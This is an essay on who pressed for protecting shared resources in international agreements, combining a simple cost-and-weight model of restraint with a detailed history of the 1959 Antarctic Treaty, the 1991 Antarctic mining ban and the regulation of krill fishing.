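# Who spoke for the commons in the Antarctic Treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and who would under AI

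## What it means to speak for a commons, and why rivals tend to neglect one

A commons is something, such as the ozone layer or the open air, that many parties use or depend on and none controls alone. Rival powers seldom protect a commons, but they did so at least three times in the second half of the twentieth century. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set a continent aside for peaceful use, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the open air, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the industrial gases that destroy ozone. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first two during the Cold War, and several of the governments that met in Montreal had chemical industries competing for the same customers. None of the governments in these agreements owned what they agreed to protect, and each knew that its rivals would share the benefit.

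The seriousness of a shared harm does not by itself explain why governments act on it, because they have ignored others just as widely shared. On ratifying the Montreal Protocol, President Ronald Reagan called it "an important milestone for the future quality of the global environment". Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, contrasts this with a later president's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, on the ground that it would seriously harm the American economy. Sandler (2017), in *Environmental cooperation*, also compares the two treaties and notes that the ozone layer and the climate are both textbook cases of a good shared by the whole world, yet only the Montreal Protocol worked. Something besides the nature of the harm must have made the difference, and possible explanations are the people involved and the cost of restraint.

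Knowing which of these mattered most would also help in judging whether anyone would press for a commons, and be heard, if AI systems did most of the work in the economy and government.

### Free riders

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account of the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets the whole gain from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so each herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. The essay begins with the nuclear arms race. Hardin quotes two writers on nuclear war, J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York, who thought that technology could not rescue two powers that were growing better armed and less secure at the same time.

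The temptation in the pasture is to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the reasoning. If the others hold back, I benefit whether or not I join them, and if they don't, my own sacrifice achieves little, so I do better by carrying on in either case. Some people will also refuse out of pride, even when contributing would benefit them, because they dislike being the "sucker" on whose effort others coast.

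Hardin thought that users of a commons could avoid ruining it only through state control or private ownership. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues reviewed three decades of research in *Revisiting the Commons* and concluded that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable". One of their examples is a grassland that spans Mongolia, Russia and China. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional shared pastures and seasonal movements, and about a tenth of its land was badly degraded. About three-quarters was badly degraded in the Russian part, which was under state collectives, and more than a third in China, which had tried collectives and then divided the land among households.

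That finding is less comforting for a global commons. The herders could watch one another and had dealt with one another for generations. Among states, as Ostrom and colleagues point out, rules need the voluntary assent of each government, so any of them can hold out for special terms, and there is no second planet to move to if the rules fail. The largest difference may be one that Barrett describes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. A court can enforce a contract between two neighbours, but no third party can effectively enforce an agreement between countries, so a treaty has to be one that its members will keep of their own accord.

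### Advocates and substitutes

An advocate is a person or body that presses decision makers to count harm to people or nature with no seat in the negotiation. In 1988 about 15,000 dead seals washed up on the shores of the North Sea and the Baltic. Many people blamed heavy metals that industry was burning and dumping at sea under West German permits. No neighbouring state was well placed to object. Poland could hardly have traced an injury to itself, fishing interests might have welcomed having fewer seals competing for fish, and every country on the coast was polluting the same water. So a group of German lawyers sued in the name of the seals. Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, helped with the case and described it in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (extract in Torres, 2010).

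The court rejected the suit because seals are not legal persons. But the press covered it widely and sympathetically, and when the dumping permit came up for renewal, the authorities revoked it. Stone credits public opinion. He had advised the lawyers, so he is an interested party when he describes their influence, but it is clear enough that they had no power over the permit themselves and changed what the authorities took into account. Stone also saw a danger in making such a role official, because the more influence a guardian has, the more others will press it to compromise its scientific and legal integrity.

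A substitute, by contrast, is another way to get what the harmful activity provided, such as a new refrigerant or an underground nuclear test. It makes the harmful activity easier to give up, so it can help even if nobody cares more about the commons.

### A small model

The simple arithmetic model below separates these influences. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Harstad (2024) defends such models in *On International Cooperation*, arguing that their simplicity makes them inaccurate but keeps the thinking clear.

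Take n equal rivals. Restraint costs each one c. Whenever one of them restrains itself, it spares the population of every rival, its own included, a harm h. The decision makers on each side count only a share of the harm to their own population. Call that share the weight, w. It runs from 0, where they are indifferent, to 1, where they count the harm in full. Then:

- a rival restrains itself alone if w × h is greater than c;
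- a rival gains from a general agreement if w × n × h is greater than c, because it pays once and its population escapes the harm from all n rivals.

Let there be two rivals, with h = 6 and, to begin with, c = 10.

| | w | c | Acting alone (w × h against c) | General agreement (w × n × h against c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight, no substitute | 1 | 10 | 6 against 10 | 12 against 10 | Only a treaty pays |
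| Half weight, no substitute | 0.5 | 10 | 3 against 10 | 6 against 10 | Nobody acts |
| Half weight, cheap substitute | 0.5 | 2 | 3 against 2 | 6 against 2 | Each acts alone |
| No weight, cheap substitute | 0 | 2 | 0 against 2 | 0 against 2 | Nobody acts |

If c is 10, a treaty is worth having only if w is above 10/12, or about 0.83. Governments can care a good deal about their people and still fall short of that. If c is 2, a treaty is worth having once w is above one-sixth, and above one-third each rival acts without one. So even when the substitute is cheap, an agreement still matters if w is between one-sixth and one-third.

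In the top row, each rival ends up 2 ahead (12 minus 10) if both keep the treaty. If one goes back to the harmful activity while the other keeps its word, the cheat still gains 6 from the other's restraint and gives up nothing, so it ends up 6 ahead and the faithful party 4 behind. Each rival therefore has reason to sign the treaty, but also to break it if it can get away with it. Theorists call this game the prisoners' dilemma.

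The gap widens with more rivals. With twenty of them, a general agreement is worthwhile at any weight above one-twelfth, yet each rival still gets only 6 from its own restraint and saves 10 by defecting. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that where many countries share a resource, agreements of this kind improve little on what each would do alone, and Harstad notes that in one standard version of the theory at most three countries join. Those results depend on the assumptions. In a many-player version of the dilemma, Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that the largest number of countries that could sustain full cooperation ranged from fewer than three to at least two hundred, depending on the problem.

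### What scientists, publics and companies can change

Scientists influence what decision makers believe h to be, which matters because decision makers can't weigh a harm they haven't noticed. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, sort countries by how vulnerable they are to the damage, which is close to h, and how much they would pay to reduce it, which is close to c. They expect vulnerable countries with low costs to push for strict rules, and sheltered countries with high costs to stall. They give the example of West Germany, which changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered.

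The scheme predicted national positions on ozone fairly well. On acid rain it explained only the countries that pushed for regulation, and in a test on climate policy that Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe, it was right about 11 of 24 countries. Vulnerability and cost clearly matter, but they leave much about countries' positions unexplained.

Some of what is left over is w, which economists who study treaties have mostly set to 1 without saying so. Harstad's model gives each country a benevolent decision maker, and he leaves political pressures to separate work. *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni, 2017) observes that the theory has "overwhelmingly assumed" governments that act in the public interest. The economist Mancur Olson gave reason to doubt this assumption in 1965, when he argued that small, tightly organised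 groups tend to get more than their share of influence in a democracy because a large, scattered majority has its own free-rider problem. For example, a dozen manufacturers who each stand to lose a fortune will hire lobbyists, while millions of people who each face a slightly higher risk of skin cancer mostly will not.

Publics and their advocates can raise the weight again, and some statistical evidence suggests that they do. Fredriksson, Neumayer and colleagues (2005), in *Environmentalism, Democracy, and Pollution Control*, found that environmental lobby groups tend to make policy stricter. Congleton (1992), in *Political Institutions and Pollution Control*, compared authoritarian and democratic governments and concluded that political institutions, more than natural resources, largely determine environmental regulation. But w can't be inferred from the form of government alone. The review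 *Democracy and the Environment* reports at best a weak positive correlation between democracy and environmental results, and puts more emphasis on the particular institutions that link leaders to citizens. It counts some targeted improvements in China among the successes. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between* (2022) likewise finds that the effect of civil liberties depends on who holds power in the society. Leaders can also raise w without public pressure. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta cite research suggesting that some of the politicians who pushed hardest for environmental protection acted on their own convictions rather than on public concern.

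Companies and engineers mostly work on c, the cost of restraint. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that in the ozone case, countries accepted more demanding rules as the cost of cutting emissions fell, and those with replacement technology to sell favoured stricter ones. A substitute can also make a promise easier to keep. Harstad points out that a country with plenty of renewable energy has less to gain by breaking a pledge to burn less fuel. But he also shows that a country may hold back its investment in substitutes before a negotiation, because a country that has already lowered its own cost of restraint is likely to be given the tightest limit.

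The model multiplies the harm, h, by the weight, w, so if the weight is zero, better science changes nothing, however large the harm it finds. A substitute then helps only if it costs no more than the activity it replaces.

### What the model leaves out

Decision makers would sometimes suffer part of the damage themselves. A ruler who breathes the same air as everyone else, or a company whose own property would be damaged, has a reason to act that does not depend on w.

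Governments may also want to restrict a rival. In the half-weight case without a substitute, a treaty offered each government a benefit of 6 against a burden of 10. If each also values the limit on its opponent at 5, the benefit rises to 11 and both sign, though neither cares any more about its people than before. An observer who saw only the signatures might easily credit public pressure.

Cheating and the cost of checking for it, however, make a treaty less attractive. At full weight, the treaty was worth 12 and cost 10. If each side must spend 3 on inspectors or instruments to be sure of the other, the cost rises to 13 and the agreement is no longer worth making. Barrett argues that a threat to punish cheating deters only if the countries making it would carry it out, and large penalties usually hurt those who impose them. States nearly always comply with their treaties, but he cautions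 that they may be signing only what they would have done anyway.

### How to tell whether anyone made a difference

Because of that suspicion, all three treaties need the same test. For each person or group that might deserve credit, one has to establish whether they acted, when they acted, and whether the outcome would have differed without them. Dates can rule out a cause, since a campaign that began after a government had made up its mind did not persuade it, but they cannot prove one. The North Sea permit lapsed after the lawsuit, for example, but West Germany might have been about to end the dumping anyway.

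Economists disagree about whether the Montreal Protocol made countries cut CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) more than they would have on their own. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, examined the cuts countries made in the late 1980s and found them entirely consistent with each country acting for itself. National income and two measures of taste accounted for most of the variation. On this account, w × h already exceeded c in the model, and the treaty recorded cuts that were already happening. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, re-examined the data behind a 1997 version of the argument and found that many of the emission figures were estimates filled in for missing values. These estimates overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to the United Nations. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The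 Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

Wagner's objection removes much of the support for the claim that the treaty changed nothing, but it does not by itself show how much the treaty changed. Swanson and Mason's answer rests on a modelled path that no country followed. For a single event such as a treaty, better evidence often comes from what a government was planning before it came under pressure and what a similar government did without that pressure.

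## The Antarctic Treaty of 1959

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, agreeing to use the region south of 60° South only for peaceful purposes. The familiar account is that scientists from many countries worked together there so well that their governments followed their example. Diplomatic papers from the two years before the signing offer a way to check this account, because they record what officials wanted while they were still deciding.

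### Seven claims on one continent

Between 1908 and 1943 seven states claimed about three-quarters of Antarctica. These claimant states were Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of them recognised one another's claims, but Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom did not, as the geographer Klaus Dodds explains in *The 1959 Antarctic Treaty* (2010). Their claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, the arm of land that reaches towards South America, and in 1952 the British and the Argentines clashed there at Hope Bay.

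The two superpowers claimed no territory in Antarctica and did not recognise other countries' claims. Muntean (2025), in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, dates the American position to 1924, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes declared that discovering land gave a country no title to it unless settlers followed. Even so, from 1936 to 1958 the US government quietly laid the basis for a claim of its own. One purpose of Operation Highjump, the navy's huge expedition of the late 1940s, was to extend American sovereignty.

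The Soviet Union also kept open the possibility of a territorial claim. When the US Navy planned a second Highjump for 1949, the Soviet media emphasized the voyage that Fabian Gottlieb von Bellingshausen had made for Russia in 1819–21. Korsmo (2007) writes in *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year* that the Soviets saw such voyages as a legitimate basis for a claim if they ever needed one.

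President Harry Truman's officials had proposed a multilateral arrangement for the continent in 1948. Every claimant except Britain and New Zealand rejected it immediately.

### The International Geophysical Year

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a programme of coordinated research on the earth, the oceans and the atmosphere. It ran from July 1957 to December 1958, and 67 countries took part. Korsmo traces it to a dinner in Maryland in April 1950, where the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman and the American radio engineer Lloyd Berkner took up the idea of a new international polar year. Chapman pointed out that the sun would be most active in 1957–58, which settled the date.

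The governments of the twelve countries that ran research programmes in Antarctica agreed to set aside legal arguments about sovereignty so that the work could go ahead. Any of them could therefore build a station on land that another claimed. The United States built one at the South Pole. The Soviet Union built one at the Pole of Inaccessibility, the hardest point on the continent to reach, and others in the sector that Australia claimed.

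The arrangement did not oblige anyone to leave when the IGY ended. Australian newspapers ran headlines such as "Reds on the ice" and speculated about secret missile bases. In March 1957 the Australian foreign minister, R. G. Casey, asked the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, to do something about the continent's political future. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met similar worries on a visit to Australia and New Zealand in February 1958, as the historian Peter Beck notes in *Fifty years on*. Beck adds that military experts might have thought the talk of missiles ignorant, because the weapons of the day had limited range and anything would have been difficult to operate in Antarctic conditions. But officials read the newspapers, and many shared the fear.

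### From the invitation to the signing

In January 1958, American officials argued about what to do, according to the US Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). Robert Murphy, a senior diplomat, warned that the United States had not decided which areas it would claim if the Soviet Union announced claims based on its IGY work. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, said the United States was spending a great deal at McMurdo, in territory that New Zealand claimed, and might be "building a house on someone else's lot".

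The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to shut the Soviet Union out of any administration of Antarctica and to claim territory as soon as possible, according to National Security Council minutes in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. Dulles backed the State Department's plan for an international arrangement instead, and President Dwight Eisenhower chose it. He also overruled the Chiefs on inviting the Soviet Union. The Soviets already had stations on the continent, and in the words of a document that Muntean quotes, "Failure to invite them would not cause them to leave."

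The invitation of May 1958 went to the eleven other countries with IGY programmes in Antarctica: the seven claimants, Belgium, Japan, South Africa and the Soviet Union. In it, Eisenhower warned that the continent could become a source of "political rivalries", according to Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*. Diplomats from the twelve countries then held sixty secret meetings to narrow their differences. The two superpowers also talked separately. In the US Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959*, the Soviet ambassador suggests that they settle all their disagreements before the conference, and the American negotiator replies that he has been trying to do that.

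The conference opened on 15 October 1959, and delegates at times threatened to walk out. France wanted to drop a clause that let a country sign without recognising anyone's claim. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* reports that the Americans told the French they considered it essential. Argentina and Chile wanted a treaty that would last only ten years. New Zealand was the only claimant prepared to surrender its territory. Its prime minister, Walter Nash, argued for an international regime, but Te Ara's *Antarctica and New Zealand* recounts that he did not succeed.

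The finished treaty has no end date. Any of the twelve signatories could ask for a review conference after thirty years, and many people, including two diplomats who had helped negotiate the treaty, later mistook this provision for an expiry date.

The treaty met domestic opposition before it was ratified. The US Senate approved it by 66 votes to 21, over the objections of members who distrusted the Soviets and thought the United States should have claimed some of the land. In Argentina, President Arturo Frondizi struggled to convince politicians and the press that the country was not giving its territory away. All twelve signatories had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, and Argentina, Australia and Chile did not do so until 23 June 1961, the day it came into force.

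### What the articles gave to whom

*The Antarctic Treaty*, which the United Nations published in 1961, has fourteen articles. Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests but allows armed forces to support research, so the US Navy could go on supplying American stations. The ban freed the countries of the Southern Hemisphere from the prospect of missiles to their south, and it assured each superpower that the other would not put any there.

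Article II continues the freedom of research that scientists had enjoyed during the IGY. This suited countries with no claim, above all the two superpowers, because they could work anywhere without asking a claimant's permission. Australia and Argentina found it hard to accept. But it gave Britain a reason to stay. Macmillan's government, which was trying to save money, had discussed pulling out in 1958. Dodds found that many British officials cared little for the territorial claim but were willing to pay for research.

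Article V prohibits nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. The request for this ban came from the countries nearest Antarctica, which had the most to gain from it.

Article VII deals with cheating by letting each of the twelve countries send observers, who have complete freedom of access at any time to every station and to ships and aircraft unloading in Antarctica. Each country may also fly over any part of the continent. The United States wanted this because it did not trust the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union got the same rights and could send observers to the American station at the South Pole.

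The twelve also gave themselves control over later decisions. Under Article IX they meet regularly to recommend further measures, and another country can join them as an equal only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica. A measure takes effect only when all of them approve it, and this consensus rule gave every claimant a veto.

### Why restraint was cheap

Article IV made the rest of the treaty possible. Signing does not require a state to give up a claim it has already made, or any grounds it may have for making one, or to accept another state's claim. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. The idea came from a Chilean, Julio Escudero, who suggested that claimants keep their claims but refrain from enforcing them. Muntean considers the American decision to adopt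 his idea one of the two main reasons the claimants agreed to negotiate in 1958 after refusing ten years earlier.

The effect is clearest on the Antarctic Peninsula. Before the treaty, if Britain put up a new hut there, Argentina had reason to put up another, because otherwise it might seem to accept Britain's claim. Under Article IV, a new hut neither strengthens nor weakens any country's claim. Each government could tell its public that it had given up nothing, which was legally true. Claimants could no longer keep others out, but they had little hope of removing the Americans or the Soviets anyway.

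The treaty also left most of the region's historically profitable industries unregulated. Whaling and sealing had been the most valuable of these, and Article VI preserves every country's rights on the high seas, where the whales were. In 1958 Eisenhower had wanted, among other things, uniform rules for developing economic resources, but the treaty has no rules on minerals because the parties postponed that dispute.

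Governments also gave up little by agreeing to military restraint. Beck argues that they had little wish to put weapons in Antarctica and mainly wanted to deny the continent to their rivals. In the earlier model, that is enough for a treaty even at a weight of 0, where neither side counts any harm to its people or to the continent. If each side loses 2 by restraining itself and gains 5 from the limit on its opponent, both sign. Both would still be tempted to cheat, which is why inspection mattered.

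How much the treaty changed is therefore hard to say. Dodds warns against assuming that peace would have lasted without it, and finds that British, Australian and New Zealand officials seriously considered what would happen if the talks failed. Antarctica might have become a nuclear testing ground, but nothing in Beck's account suggests that any of the twelve had firm plans to test there. So they were mostly giving up things they might have wanted later, which probably made 1959 the best time to ask them.

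Article IV did not end the competition altogether. A 1996 White House report, which Muntean quotes, describes the year-round American presence as protecting "the U.S. position on sovereignty", even though the treaty prevents any station from affecting a claim.

### Did scientists make the treaty?

The case for the scientists is fairly good. The twelve signatories were the twelve countries that had worked in Antarctica during the IGY, and Article II mentions the IGY by name. Paul Berkman, a polar researcher, argues in *Common interests in the international space of Antarctica* that science was the basis on which the superpowers and the other ten states could cooperate. Muntean also attributes the change between 1948 and 1958 to the IGY, which had shown that rivals with conflicting claims could work side by side.

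Dodds is more sceptical. The IGY arrangement worked partly because everyone knew it would end after eighteen months, and a government that tolerated a foreign station for that long had not agreed to a permanent one. Science was not always a peaceful influence either. In the 1940s and 1950s Argentina, Chile and Britain fought what Dodds calls a "science war" on the peninsula, each surveying and mapping it so that it could claim to have the best maps. Dodds thinks the scientists were arguably making a bad situation worse, although they may not have realised it.

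Beck puts more weight on the Cold War and quotes Henry Dater, an American official, who wrote in July 1959 that the United States could not withdraw from Antarctica because its prestige was at stake. "Science is the shield behind which these activities are carried out", he wrote. John Heap, who spent nearly thirty years on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office, also denied that the negotiators were altruistic. He thought they gained little from the treaty and signed it for fear of the chaos that the rival claims might cause without it.

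The planning of the IGY was tied to defence. Berkner had been executive secretary of the US Research and Development Board, which coordinated military research, and Korsmo found that the board's panels and working groups had already looked into every topic the IGY went on to study. Korsmo still regards the programme as a step towards open, civilian science, and says it gave diplomats a framework for negotiating the treaty.

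These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The comparison between 1948 and 1958 can't show that the IGY changed governments' minds, because by 1958 the IGY had also brought the Soviets to Antarctica, which gave the negotiators their most urgent problem. Scientists can fairly take credit for giving the negotiators a working model. But officials decided to negotiate because they were worried about Soviet claims and bases, and a successful research programme probably wouldn't have moved them without that worry.

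### Who pressed for the nuclear ban

The nuclear ban is the article that comes closest to showing advocacy for the commons. When the conference began, the parties had already agreed to ban nuclear weapons and weapons tests. Four days later Argentina proposed to ban all nuclear explosions, including those for research or industry, because of the danger of fallout, the radioactive material that settles on land and sea after an explosion. The historian Ryan Musto writes in *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions* (Americas Quarterly) that the proposal shocked the other delegations. The United States objected that peaceful explosions might one day be useful to science in Antarctica.

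By early November the conference was discussing a weaker text from Australia and Argentina, which would have allowed non-military explosions after notice and consultation. Phleger sets out the positions in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*. Argentina and Chile still preferred a complete ban, and New Zealand listed one first among four options. The Soviet Union wanted to cut the proposed sentence short, leaving a complete ban, but would also have accepted a treaty with no article on the subject.

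Whether to ban nuclear explosions was the last question the conference settled, and the United States gave way. In Musto's account, it cared more about winning a propaganda victory and keeping Soviet missiles and communist China out of Antarctica than about the right to set off explosions it had no pressing need for. It kept a way out of the ban, because under Article V the rules of a wider nuclear agreement would apply in Antarctica if all twelve countries joined it. Eisenhower described the prohibition as holding "pending general international agreement on the subject", and talks on a general test ban were under way in Geneva at the time.

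Argentine officials said that public opinion left them no choice. The Americans suspected that diplomats who sided with the opposition were trying to embarrass Frondizi before an election. Both may have been right, since the issue could hardly have hurt Frondizi unless voters cared about it. *Particular generalisation* (2008), a history of the American part in the treaty, credits the anti-nuclear movement of the period with influencing the inclusion of the ban, against initial American opposition. The sequence of events fits, because Washington opposed a complete ban, came under pressure and then conceded. But the pressure reached the conference through governments whose people lived nearest to Antarctica and feared fallout at home.

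### India and the countries left out

India had no claim and no station in Antarctica, but in 1956 and again in 1958 it tried to raise the continent's future at the United Nations. In *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt on Note from the United States*, Dutt (1958) complained that a copy of the American invitation had reached Delhi only through the British, and concluded that the Americans did not want to recognise any Indian interest. Six weeks later, in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to Prime Minister Nehru*, he proposed putting Antarctica on the agenda of the next General Assembly. By August 1959, in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt on Antarctica*, he was advising against raising the issue because it would needlessly antagonise Chile and Argentina.

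India's attempts caused what Dodds describes as diplomatic panic and reminded the twelve that other countries might soon want a say. Eisenhower was among those who worried. American policy in 1959 was to keep Antarctica out of the United Nations for fear of "political maneuvering" there, and *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for the conference, insisted on excluding countries with a "merely political interest". India did not get a seat, but it probably helped to bring the treaty about by giving the twelve another reason to settle the matter quickly among themselves.

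### Who spoke for the continent

Hardly anybody spoke for the commons in the Antarctic Treaty. Antarctica has no native population, so, as Berkman points out, there were no residents to object to weapons tests. None of the six aims that Eisenhower approved in 1958 concerned its wildlife or its ice. *The Economist* welcomed the treaty in 1961 as bringing "peace for penguins, the only permanent residents", but that peace was a by-product of a dispute over other matters.

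The treaty's only provision on living nature is half a line in Article IX, which lists "preservation and conservation of living resources" among the subjects that future meetings might discuss. The historian Alessandro Antonello, whom Needham (2019) interviewed for *The geopolitics of Antarctica*, says that the negotiators had a "relatively inert and geophysical concept of the environment". They saw Antarctica as mostly rock, ice and weather. The idea of Antarctica as living and fragile came later, along with the first rules to protect its animals and plants, in 1964.

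There was no alarmed public to make up for this. The sixty preparatory meetings were secret, and few people outside Argentina, Australia, Chile and New Zealand followed Antarctic affairs. In Argentina, the people who cared mostly wanted to keep the territory, which made restraint harder for Frondizi. Australians were alarmed about Soviet missiles.

Scientists, who would have been the obvious advocates, were not yet an epistemic community on this subject, meaning a network of experts in several countries who share a diagnosis of a problem and are heard by governments. They shared a research programme and needed governments to give them access. When the geologist Laurence Gould compared the treaty to Magna Carta in the Senate hearings, he was supporting a text that diplomats had already signed. Nash had perhaps the broadest view of anyone at the conference, but it concerned who should govern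 the land.

The gap soon had practical consequences. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, but not nuclear power. From 1962 to 1972 the United States ran a defective reactor at McMurdo Station. According to Musto, the reactor contaminated more than 12,000 tons of soil, which the Americans later dug up and shipped to California.

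## The Antarctic mining ban of 1991 and the deadlock over krill

The Antarctic Treaty left minerals and sea life, the two things people were most likely to want from the region, to later meetings. The treaty states banned mining in 1991. They are still divided over krill, the small crustaceans that much of Antarctica's wildlife eats, and in October 2026 the governments that manage the Southern Ocean failed for the tenth year running to create a new marine reserve. Many of the same governments and campaign groups took part in both disputes.

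### A convention to permit mining

Interest in Antarctic minerals grew in the 1970s, when oil prices rose and a research ship drilling in the Ross Sea found traces of gas. In 1977 the treaty states agreed to hold off on mining while they worked on rules. Negotiations began in 1982 under a New Zealand diplomat, Christopher Beeby, and in June 1988 the states met in Wellington and adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities.

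The convention would have allowed mining but made it difficult to start. Companies could have prospected without approval from the new institutions, but to go further they would have needed a commission to agree by consensus to open the area. A smaller committee of states would then have issued the permits. Supporters of the convention thought strict rules were safer than none, because the 1977 restraint was voluntary and states might abandon it after a big discovery. Opponents replied that a body created to regulate mining would eventually approve some.

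The main opponent was the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), an alliance of environmental groups formed in 1978, which wanted the continent to become a "world park". Negotiators met in private, but campaigners obtained drafts and printed them in a newsletter. In 1987 Greenpeace built its own base at Cape Evans, near the American station at McMurdo, and kept a small crew there through the winters. The base allowed the group to document rubbish and sewage at government stations that few journalists ever saw, though it could not win Greenpeace a vote, since only states can join the treaty. In France the undersea film-maker Jacques Cousteau collected more than a million signatures against the convention.

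Two accidents helped the opponents of mining. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground near an American station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked about 600,000 litres of diesel. Two months later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled tens of thousands of tonnes of crude oil in Alaska. The spills made it harder to argue that companies could drill safely in icy water, although neither ship had anything to do with Antarctic mining.

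The convention could not take effect unless all seven claimant states ratified it. In May 1989 the Australian government under Bob Hawke announced that it would not sign. France, under Prime Minister Michel Rocard, sided with Australia, and that autumn the two countries proposed a full agreement on environmental protection instead. Britain, the United States and some other governments supported the convention for longer, but they could not bring it into force without Australia and France.

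### The ban and the year 2048

The treaty states signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection, known as the Madrid Protocol, on 4 October 1991, and it came into force on 14 January 1998. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. The ban has no end date, though many reports say that it expires in 2048. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), a commentary from a Polish research institute, can leave the same impression when it says that China may turn to mineral extraction "after 2048".

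What changes in 2048 is the procedure for amending the protocol. Until then, an amendment needs the agreement of all the consultative parties, which are the states with a vote at treaty meetings. From 14 January 2048 any one of them may call a review conference, and the following rules apply:

- The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all the parties, provided that the majority includes three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991.
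- The amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the 1991 group.
- The mining ban stays in place unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, so any proposal to lift the ban must contain one.

Each of those 26 states will therefore still be able to keep the ban in place. The United States, which thought the draft too rigid and delayed its agreement in the summer of 1991, obtained a withdrawal clause. If an amendment adopted by a conference has not come into force within three years, any party may withdraw from the protocol on two years' notice. A state could use this clause to leave only from about 2053, and only if most of the others had already voted to relax the rules.

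### How much the campaign achieved

There is clear evidence that the campaign against mining changed what governments planned to do. Governments had spent six years writing rules for a mining industry, with Australian diplomats helping to draft them, and had adopted the rules by consensus. Three years later the same governments signed a ban. The Antarctic Treaty negotiations of the 1950s offer no evidence this clear of advocates changing a policy.

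Hawke's government had other reasons too. His treasurer, Paul Keating, objected early on that the convention would weaken Australia's claim to its sector and its right to royalties. Australia also exported coal and iron ore and did not need new competitors. An election was due within a year, and Labor expected to need environmentalists' votes. This last reason hardly diminishes the campaign's role, since campaigners had helped to make those votes matter.

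The stronger reason for caution is that the ban cost almost nothing. Nobody was mining in Antarctica, so no company lost income and no miners lost their jobs. Nor had anyone found a deposit worth mining under ice or among icebergs. In the earlier model, c was close to zero, so even a small weight on the harm could tip the decision. Mining might well not have begun under the 1988 convention either, because any member of its commission could have refused to open an area. The campaign probably changed the law much more than it changed what anyone did. But the law may matter later if minerals become scarcer or drilling cheaper, because a government that wants to mine will first have to persuade all the others.

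### Rules for fishing

Krill fishing was already under way when governments began to regulate it. Krill look like small shrimp and gather in enormous schools. Fleets process them into meal and oil, mainly for fish farms but also for pet food and dietary supplements, as De Augustinis (2026) reports in *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*. Soviet ships dominated the early fishery and caught more than a third of all the krill in official records, which begin in 1973.

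The treaty states responded with the Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, which they signed in 1980 and which came into force on 7 April 1982. *The governance of Antarctic krill* (2026) describes it as an answer to growing commercial interest in Antarctic fisheries. In his interview with Needham, the historian Alessandro Antonello argues that the treaty states also had a self-interested motive, because taking charge of conservation secured an "exclusive" space for them.

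The convention's objective is conservation, which it defines as including "rational use", meaning fishing. Decisions are made by a commission, also called CCAMLR, which now has 27 members (26 countries and the European Union). It decides matters of substance by consensus, as the treaty meetings do. A Scientific Committee, on which every member has a seat, advises it.

Most krill fishing takes place in the Atlantic sector of the Southern Ocean, which includes the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula. The catch limit there is 5.61 million tonnes a year, but fleets must stop at 620,000 tonnes, the "trigger level", until CCAMLR's members agree how to divide the larger amount among smaller areas. Members feared that boats would otherwise crowd into a few places and take the food of local penguins and seals, a danger they had recognised by the early 1990s, according to CCAMLR's assessment of the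 stock. They set the trigger level by adding up the largest catches reported from each part of the sector, not by estimating how much krill the ecosystem could spare. It did not restrict fishing until 2025, when the catch first reached it.

### The Ross Sea reserve

In 2009 CCAMLR committed to creating a system of marine reserves across the Southern Ocean and set up a small one near the South Orkney Islands, but the next took much longer. New Zealand and the United States proposed a reserve of 1.3 million square kilometres in the Ross Sea, and Australia, France and the European Union offered to cut their East Antarctic proposal almost in half. China and Russia blocked both plans in 2014, according to *Russia and China thwart dream for marine sanctuary in Antarctica* (The Moscow Times, 2014).

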